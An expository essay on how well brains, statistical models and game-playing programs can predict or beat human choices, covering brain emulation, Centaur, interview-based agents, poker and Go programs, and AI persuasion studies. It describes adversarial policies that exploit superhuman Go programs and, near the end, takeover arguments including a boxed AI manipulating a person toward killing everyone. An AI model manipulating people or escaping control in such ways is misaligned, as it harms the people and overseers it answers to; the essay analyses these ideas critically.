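Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and a simulation if it merely matches the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. A perfect simulator, as defined here, would be an emulation in their terms.

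The table summarises their account of progress by 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Some eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Adult fruit fly | Complete brain maps for both sexes | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
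| Mouse | A cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex, partly with inferred wiring |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | No behaviour; large runs only tested the computers |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much researchers still have to assume. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that Shiu's group took the wiring from a map of one female fly's 139,255 neurons. Nobody could measure each neuron's threshold and timing, so the group gave every neuron the same values. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then used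 light to activate the corresponding neurons in living flies and found that some but not all of the model's predictions were correct.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself, turning towards a smell and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had released code for the brain model, which was based on Shiu's, but not for the new part, the connection between the brain and the body. Without that code, outsiders couldn't easily check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring.

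None of this work predicts what a particular animal will do. The mapped fly was dead, so Shiu's group had to test the predictions on other flies. The model is evidence about what flies tend to do when they taste sugar, and it might miss whatever made the mapped fly different. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

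Mapping brains is getting cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly for human checking. Its author now thinks that new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million, and that a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) were more doubtful, partly because earlier projects had failed, and some thought emulation might never happen.

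### Inputs and speed

The copy must also receive what the person will see and hear, as well as signals from a body, including hormones. Aaronson suggests that devices could transmit everything she perceives to the predictor in real time, and in 2013 he thought this might be possible in 50 or 100 years. By his standard, a person is predictable if the predictor can work out how she would respond to any given inputs. In a game, though, the predictor must also know in advance which inputs she will get. This is easier in a bare room with two boxes than in a street where a friend might phone her.

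Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to decide, and the predictor needs the last 10 to act on the forecast. If the copy of her brain starts when she does, it has 20 seconds to reach the decision, so it must run at least one and a half times as fast as she does.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 100 trillion operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same memory per neuron, simulating a human brain of 86 billion neurons would need the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. That would be expensive but feasible, although moving data between so many chips would slow the simulation.

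These estimates assume that a simple model of each neuron is good enough. Heninger and Johnson point out that if single neurons behave chaotically, the copy might have to include their proteins or even their atoms, which would make emulation far harder and perhaps impossible.

### Which choices a noisy copy gets right

Suppose a person prefers one of two options, but random noise in her brain sometimes makes her choose the other. The copy has exactly the same preference, but its noise is independent of hers. The table gives the strength of the preference in standard deviations of the noise, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

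| Strength of preference | One run of the copy is right | Most common result of many runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Running the copy many times averages out the noise in the copy's choices, but the forecast remains uncertain because the person's own choice is also noisy. Repeated runs also don't correct a faulty scan, because if the scan gets the person's preference wrong, every run will have the same error.

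A noisy copy would do well on choices that follow from settled habits, strong tastes or firm principles, but badly on near-ties, such as which of two identical tins the person takes from a shelf. It would also do badly on anything that depends on news the person hasn't heard yet. Near-ties can be important, since someone evenly torn over a job offer might be as hard to predict as someone choosing between tins. Aaronson imagines a machine that predicts what people eat for dinner and which socks they wear but regularly fails to predict their most life-altering decisions.

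Most people who have thought about Newcomb's problem have a firm view, so a copy would probably predict them well. In Chicken, the more determined the chooser is to go straight, the more reliably a copy will predict it, which helps her because a predictor that expects her to go straight has reason to swerve. In matching pennies, she can protect herself by staying equally likely to choose heads or tails until the last moment. People are bad at this, as the guessing machines showed, so even a noisy copy would probably win money from most of them unless they chose by flipping a coin.

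## Statistical models that predict people's choices

Nobody has a working copy of a human brain, but researchers already forecast people's choices with statistical models, which learn from records of what people have done or said. These models are bounded predictors. Four recent projects measured how well such models do on laboratory tasks, survey answers, new games and hotel bookings. They used different scores, and it is easy to read more into the scores than they support. (Every figure below without a named source is the author's own arithmetic.)

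### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 psychology experiments transcribed into plain language, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In many of the tasks, a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines and learns from the results which one pays better.

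Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the person had done so far in the session. It then gave a probability for each possible next choice. If p_t is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made in round t, its score over T rounds is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

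A lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability a model assigned to the actual choice, which is easier to interpret. The table shows these probabilities for the main test and for three tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
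|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logic problems | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

These probabilities are not accuracy rates. If every choice had two options, and Centaur were well calibrated and equally confident each time, a typical probability of 0.64 would mean that it predicted the person's choice correctly about 84 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, the specialised models' 0.57 would mean about 75 per cent.

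The comparison also favours Centaur somewhat, because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's only information about a person is her earlier choices in the same session. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 largely lacks information about individual differences, such as age and personality, and they hope to add it.

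### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

Suppose a person plays one of two slot machines for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the other for the next 50. A predictor that always repeats the person's last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But it misses the switch, and if it were used to play the game, it would never leave the first machine.

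*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of this kind to test separately whether a model can predict a person's next choice and whether it can produce a plausible session without any human choices to go on. In its version, the better machine pays 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, and the two swap after round 50. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs not at all. The choices in this test came from a simple learning model rather than people, so it is weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

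Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 against 52.8 points) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. The two groups used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. On a card-sorting test that Centaur had never trained on, a specialised model was better both at predicting the next choice and at producing whole sessions.

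This distinction matters for most of the cases considered so far. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes for the first time has no earlier rounds for the predictor to extrapolate from, so Centaur's score for predicting people's next choices is weak evidence of how well it would predict this one.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relies on the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur did worse in both cases but still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or switch. Shannon's guessing machine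 used the same kind of pattern. Such patterns predict choices well while people stay in a routine, but a predictor that makes little use of the instructions could miss a change in the rules that the person notices at once.

Other critics deny that Centaur works like a mind. Those cited in a *Science* news report (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can, and respond faster. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues described one well-known task to other language models without training them on it, and some fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did.

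A correct forecast is useful to a predictor however it was produced, so these objections matter less here than in psychology. But they do mean that Centaur's success is not evidence that anyone can simulate a particular mind. Some researchers already use Centaur in place of human participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur supplied 25 synthetic participants for each experiment, and the researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans. That could be true even if Centaur were poor at forecasting individuals.

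### Agents built from interviews

Another way to predict people's choices is to ask them about themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later.

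In the revised version of the study, Park and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They scored it on 150 survey questions without showing it the person's answers. Random guessing would have been right 35 per cent of the time, and participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time.

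| Basis of the forecast | Answers matched | As a share of 79.5% | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, plus training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

The last column shows how far each method closes the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. Age, sex, race and similar facts close almost none of the gap, while an interview closes half. The last row comes from a smaller language model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, so it couldn't do as well on a question nobody had yet answered.

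People often quote a figure of 85 per cent from the original version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85 per cent of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers, not 85 per cent of answers predicted correctly. This scale can make predictions look more accurate than they are. In the table, a forecaster who knows nothing about the participants and always gives the most common answer scores 75 per cent on it.

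The interview and survey answers improved predictions of participants' other opinions but not of their choices in the economic games, where money was at stake. These games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, are the part of the study closest to the games in earlier sections. The model's average error was 0.27 using only demographics and 0.29 using the interview and survey answers, while participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people did to the choices that would earn them the most money.

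### How inconsistency limits a forecast

Suppose a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers when she takes a survey again, and a model is 85 per cent as consistent with her as she is with herself. It then matches

$$0.85\times 0.80 = 0.68$$

or 68 per cent of her answers. If the most common answer would have matched 60 per cent, the model's knowledge of her has gained eight percentage points.

Her own consistency looks like a ceiling on what any predictor could do, but it isn't quite one. Suppose that on every yes-or-no question she gives her preferred answer with probability q, independently each time. She repeats herself when she gives that answer twice or the other answer twice, so

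$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = 0.80, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q\approx 0.887$$

A predictor that always names the person's preferred answer is right 88.7 per cent of the time, which is more often than she repeats her own earlier answer. This is because the predictor's answer has no noise, while her earlier answer and her current one both do. For the same reason, running a noisy copy of a brain many times gave more accurate predictions than running it once.

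She could also reach 80 per cent by always answering 60 per cent of the questions the same way and choosing by coin toss on the rest. The best possible predictor would then score 80 per cent, by getting all of the firm answers and half of the others right. A model that matched 68 per cent of her answers would be right on half of the coin tosses but wrong on one in five of the firm answers.

For yes-or-no questions, the real limit is always between 80 and 88.7 per cent. Retesting people once can't show where in that range it falls, because slight doubt about every question and complete indecision about a few can produce the same overall share of repeated answers.

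### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, predicted how people would play games nobody had played before. They started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should consider 18, and so on. Manning and Horton told copies of the language model GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of copies that best matched an older set of fewer than 200 human choices.

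They later defined 883,320 new games by changing the range of numbers, the bonus and the way the money was divided. Some games were cooperative, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as a Nash equilibrium did. At that rate, if the equilibrium gave a choice a probability of 10 per cent, the mixture would give it about 14 per cent. The mixture also gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as a standard cognitive-hierarchy model, which also assumes that players reason to different depths.

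The content of the instructions mattered. Manning and Horton also tried telling the model to imitate historical figures or personality types. Some mixtures of these instructions matched people's choices in one version of the original game but not in others. With enough odd instructions to choose from, some combination will fit almost any dataset by chance, and testing that combination on a different game reveals this.

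These forecasts are about the spread of choices in a population, not what a particular player will do. Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes to a question and 40 per cent say no. A forecaster who predicts "yes" for everyone is right about 60 per cent of individuals but badly wrong about the population, because she predicts that nobody will say no. A forecaster who labels a random 60 per cent of people "yes" and the rest "no" gets the population split exactly right, but is right about only 52 per cent of individuals.

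A forecast about the population is often enough for someone who plays a stranger once. If most people ask for 17 in the first game, a player can ask for 16 without knowing anything about her opponent. But such a forecast would be no use to Newcomb's predictor, which has to tell whether each person is a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

Errors in predicting individuals don't necessarily cancel out across a group. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics made people's answers too similar, linked their attitudes too closely and exaggerated the effects of experiments. Adding interviews and surveys only about halved most of these distortions.

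### New opponents in a persuasion game

In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues studied people who played a phone game against bots that tried to persuade them. The bot plays a travel agent. It sees seven scored reviews of a hotel and sends the player the text of one, without its score. The player books the hotel or stays at home, and earns a point for booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The bot's goal is to get a booking whether or not the hotel is good. After ten rounds, a player with enough points moves on to another bot.

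The data cover 87,204 decisions by the 245 people who beat all six of their bots. Shapira and colleagues trained their models on 210 of these players and tested them on the other 35, who had faced a different set of six bots.

The simplest method predicts that a player will do what most other players did after reading the same review, and it was right 77.4 per cent of the time. The best model, which also used the player's earlier decisions and results, was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the review, and the player's history added about six percentage points.

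Some of that improvement came from a very crude kind of simulation. Shapira and colleagues invented players who followed a few simple rules, such as booking if recent reviews had proved trustworthy, and who made more correct decisions as they gained experience. Adding these players to the training data raised the accuracy of one of their models from 82.6 to 83.6 per cent. Adding invented players who didn't improve with experience did not raise accuracy. Training on invented players alone gave an accuracy of only 78.6 per cent.

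Accuracy also differs greatly between easy and hard decisions. Shapira and colleagues trained 15 versions of the same model and called a decision hard if the versions disagreed about it. On the 15 per cent of decisions that were hard, the original model was right 53.7 per cent of the time and the improved one 60.8 per cent. On the rest, the improved model was right about 88 per cent of the time. A predictor that can identify its unreliable forecasts can decline to bet on them, and its accuracy on the remaining forecasts would be higher than its overall average.

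To measure the effect of a new opponent separately, Shapira and colleagues trained models on 34 players in each condition. Accuracy was 81.8 per cent when the training data came from the same bots and 80.2 per cent when it came from different ones. The drop is small, given that they had deliberately chosen two sets of bots with very different strategies. But every bot followed a short fixed rule about which review to send, so a human salesman who changed his approach halfway through would be a harder test.

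### When the person has a reason to differ

None of these studies tested people who could gain by making the model's forecast wrong. Psych-101 consists of experiments that were already finished. Park and colleagues' participants had no stake in whether the model matched their answers, and the money Manning and Horton's players earned from the game didn't depend on anyone's predictions. Shapira and colleagues told players that the travel agents had their own strategies and earned a reward for every booking, but the instructions don't mention that anyone would predict the players' decisions. The bots didn't use the models' forecasts.

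The scores therefore apply to people behaving naturally. In the cybersecurity experiments mentioned under matching pennies, modelling the attackers became much less useful once they realised what the defender was doing. The same could happen to any of these models. Suppose a model is right about 68 per cent of people on a choice between two options. If 27 per cent of people guess its forecast and do the opposite, its accuracy falls to just under 50 per cent. They might not need access to the model to do this, because it probably predicts that most people will do what they usually do, and people often know what that is.

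People don't always want to avoid prediction, however. In Chicken, the chooser wants the other driver to foresee that she will go straight. In Newcomb's problem, she wants the predictor to expect one-boxing whatever she does, so she has a reason to mislead it. An interview would then be a poor basis for prediction, because anyone who knew that the transcript would decide whether the box held a million dollars would say that she takes one box. Records of choices she made before she knew about the game would be harder to fake.

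### One choice with a lot at stake

The studies also don't measure how well a model predicts one-time choices that people care about a great deal, such as whether to accept a settlement or leave a marriage. The participants' choices would have had only minor consequences if they went wrong. High stakes might make people easier to predict, since they may have strong reasons for one option, or harder, since they may think longer, ask for advice and find information that the predictor lacks.

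Gains over a simple baseline offer a starting point for a rough estimate of accuracy. Detailed knowledge of a person added 13.5 percentage points for survey answers, about six for hotel bookings and nothing for economic games. If a choice divides people evenly, adding these gains to 50 per cent gives an accuracy between 50 and about 64 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because an even split leaves more room for improvement than the baselines in the studies did, but the evidence does not support 90 per cent. If nine people in ten would choose the same way, a predictor can reach 90 per cent without any information about the person, but it might not identify those who would choose differently.

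An accuracy of 60 per cent, if it held for both kinds of chooser, would be enough for some of the earlier arguments. It exceeds the 0.5005 at which an evidential reasoner takes one box and the 5/9 at which the human in the division game should write 9. But it is far below the 0.98 that a driver in Chicken needs to go straight safely when a crash has a payoff of −95.

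## Programs that beat people without simulating them

Models that forecast people's choices are still fairly inaccurate, but a program may not need to forecast people's choices to beat them. Programs have beaten the best human players at poker, chess and Go, mostly without any model of the person they were playing.

### Poker without a model of the opponent

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. According to Communications of the ACM, it won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where the big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make at the start of each hand. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, said its techniques use no human data and no expert knowledge of the game. It therefore began the match with no information about how its opponents, or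 any other people, play.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how Libratus computes a plan for the whole game in advance and then fills in the details. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain the method that leading poker programs used to compute such plans, called counterfactual regret minimisation:

1. The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself.
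2. After each hand, it goes back over its decisions and works out how much more or less it would have won with each of the other available actions.
3. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called the action's regret.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

In a common version of the last step, if R(a) is the regret for action a, the program plays a with probability

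$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

So if the totals are −5 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for raising, it calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest. (The author made up this example and calculated every figure below without a named source.)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the players alternate seats, someone who plays an exact equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

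In matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy can't win on average either. Poker is different because players can make mistakes that cost them money even against an opponent who isn't looking for them. A version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, sponge, shows how. Sponge ties with paper and loses to rock and scissors. Playing rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time is still an equilibrium strategy. It breaks even against those three moves and wins two thirds of a point on average against sponge. Someone who plays sponge one time in ten therefore loses about 0.07 points a round to an opponent who knows nothing about her.

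If Libratus played an exact equilibrium, people could lose to it only through their own mistakes, and a player who made none would break even. An omniscient predictor could beat even that player, because it would foresee her bluffs.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, plays the six-player game, in which an equilibrium strategy doesn't have the same guarantee. Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents. In a 2019 test, 13 professionals played 10,000 hands against one copy of it, five at a time. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies.

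Pluribus won by 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands in the first test and 3.2 in the second, with standard errors of 2.5 and 1.5. Brown and Sandholm call the first figure a very high win rate for this game, but the evidence for Pluribus's advantage is weaker than for Libratus's. A two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the first test runs from about −0.1 to 9.7, so it just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which gives a 2.8 per cent chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus had no advantage.

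Pluribus also has a defence against prediction. If it bet only when it held the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold. So before it acts, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balances these plans so that its bets don't reveal its cards. Darren Elias, who played against five copies of it, said in AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) that its major strength was mixing its play. He said humans try to do this too, but most can't do it in a perfectly random and consistent way.

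### Playing safely and exploiting habits

A safe strategy often wins less than it could. Suppose the sponge player uses her other three moves equally often. An opponent who knows this can play rock every time and win 0.10 a round instead of 0.07. But if she notices, she can switch to paper and win every round. *StratFormer* (2026) makes the general point that the best response to a model of an opponent can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong.

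Some poker programs have taken this risk. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) describes one, Loki, which observes its opponents and gradually changes its betting and bluffing to exploit their patterns. Brown and Sandholm decided against this for Pluribus, saying that existing techniques needed too many hands to compete with human ability except in small games.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, discuss methods that try to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the equilibrium payoff on average. For example, if a player follows the equilibrium strategy and his opponent plays sponge three times, he gains 2 points on average from those mistakes. He can then play rock twice and, even if he loses both times, still break even on average. These methods start from an equilibrium strategy, but no-limit hold'em is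 too large for anyone to compute one exactly. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only the worst average result that the program's approximate strategy could suffer.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learns to exploit weak play. The program won more than a baseline program did against every weak opponent tested. In Leduc poker, it also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. But Leduc poker uses only six cards, and Kuhn poker, the other test game, uses three. The programs that beat professionals won by playing safely.

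### Chess engines and models of chess players

Chess has no hidden information, so an engine doesn't need to bluff. It typically searches some number of moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches, assuming that both sides play as well as possible from there. It then chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. If the opponent plays a worse move, the engine benefits without having predicted the mistake.

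Other programs are designed to predict what people will actually play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts a player's next move from the current position, the positions just before it and both players' ratings. The researchers tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out openings and moves made under time pressure. Its top prediction matched the move played 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 for the best earlier model and 52.0 for its predecessor, Maia-2. A player has more than 30 available moves per turn on average (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024), so Maia-3's accuracy is far better than chance. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent for another recent model, but on different games, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

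Stronger players are easier to predict, up to a point. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 correctly predicted about 52 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800. This may be because strong players agree more often about which move is best. Knowing who is playing helps little. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), training Maia-2 further on individual players' games improved its average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent.

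Chess engines don't win by predicting people better. Monroe and colleagues used the same neural network design to predict human moves and to play strong chess. The version trained on human games became Maia-3. Training the design on games that an engine had played against itself added more than 100 rating points to the engine Leela Chess Zero, which went on to beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in tournaments. A program that always played the move Maia-3 ranked most likely would probably make many of the same mistakes as the people Maia-3 predicts.

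A forecast could still help an engine choose a trap that a particular opponent would fall into. This might matter if the engine were losing, but an engine that already wins nearly every game would gain little from it.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Chess ratings predict results without predicting any moves. If one player is rated D points above another, the standard Elo formula gives the stronger player an average score of

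$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives an average of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. By contrast, if each of Maia-3's guesses has an independent 57.1 per cent chance of being right, it will predict ten moves in a row only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

A weaker player can't foresee every move of a much stronger one, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. But she can be confident that she will lose, because the stronger player has beaten many people like her. He can win without foreseeing her moves, as long as he has a good answer to whichever one she plays.

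This confidence depends on the new opponent being like the earlier ones. It can be badly misplaced against someone who has trained specifically to find the stronger player's weaknesses.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When choosing its moves, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

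The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Researchers measure a Go program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary, which human amateurs can beat, won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the adversary.

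People could also copy the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

This is partly a success for simulation, since the adversary had access to its opponent's neural network. But it simulated only a version of KataGo that doesn't search ahead. Against KataGo with up to 128 visits, a full simulation worked no better. Full simulation did help an earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. It raised that adversary's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits from 15 to 88 per cent. The expert who copied the later method ran no simulation and needed to know only that KataGo consistently misjudges one kind of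 position.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, as the poker programs did, but this didn't make it unbeatable. Only an exact equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, and nobody can compute one for a game as large as Go. Wang and colleagues suggest that the poker programs' method might be more robust. We can't tell from the poker matches, because the professionals had far less opportunity to find weaknesses than an adversary that trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor.

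*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the team put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

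| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Examples of the attack (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences made the programs harder to beat, especially when they searched a lot, and worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. In the nine-round defence, each new version learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95 per cent of the time. But new adversaries kept finding variations that a human would easily handle. One used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power and beat it 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits, though only 4 per cent at 4,096.

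### Persuading people better than experts do

Persuasion has no fixed rules, and the listener usually isn't trying to beat the speaker. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which it was. The table shows how many more points each group of humans moved opinion than a chat about a non-political topic did, and how many more points the AI systems moved it than the humans did.

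| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

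In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come from general skill, particularly how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the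 number of accurate ones.

Making many claims could partly substitute for predicting which one will persuade the listener. Suppose each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of changing a particular person's mind. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. A perfect simulator could find such a claim in advance and make only that one. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this explanation, but their data can't distinguish it from others, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

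The AI may still have adapted its arguments to each person, since it could read their replies. The coached debaters could also adapt, and the limited AI only matched their results. The experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't show whether the AI could have predicted whose opinions would move.

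## Arguments about superintelligent agents under each kind of predictor

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical agent far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. People sometimes reason about such an agent as if it could also foresee whatever anyone will do, which isn't part of the definition. Some of their conclusions need that extra assumption and others don't. (The author made up the examples below that have no named source, and calculated the figures.)

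### Foreseeing every human response

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) retells the most extreme version of this idea, a story in which somebody talks to an AI kept in a box. Something the AI says makes him use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the argument ridiculous because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable, but adds that few people's worries depend on it.

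More careful writers claim less. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argue that an AI might improve very quickly and describe how it could then come to dominate humanity. The argument that it would outmanoeuvre every human response goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent agent would foresee how people will respond to what it does.
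2. It would have a good answer to each response.
3. So whatever people did, it would get its way.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a version that doesn't need the first step, in which the AI gradually gains power and resources because its greater intelligence makes them easier to get.

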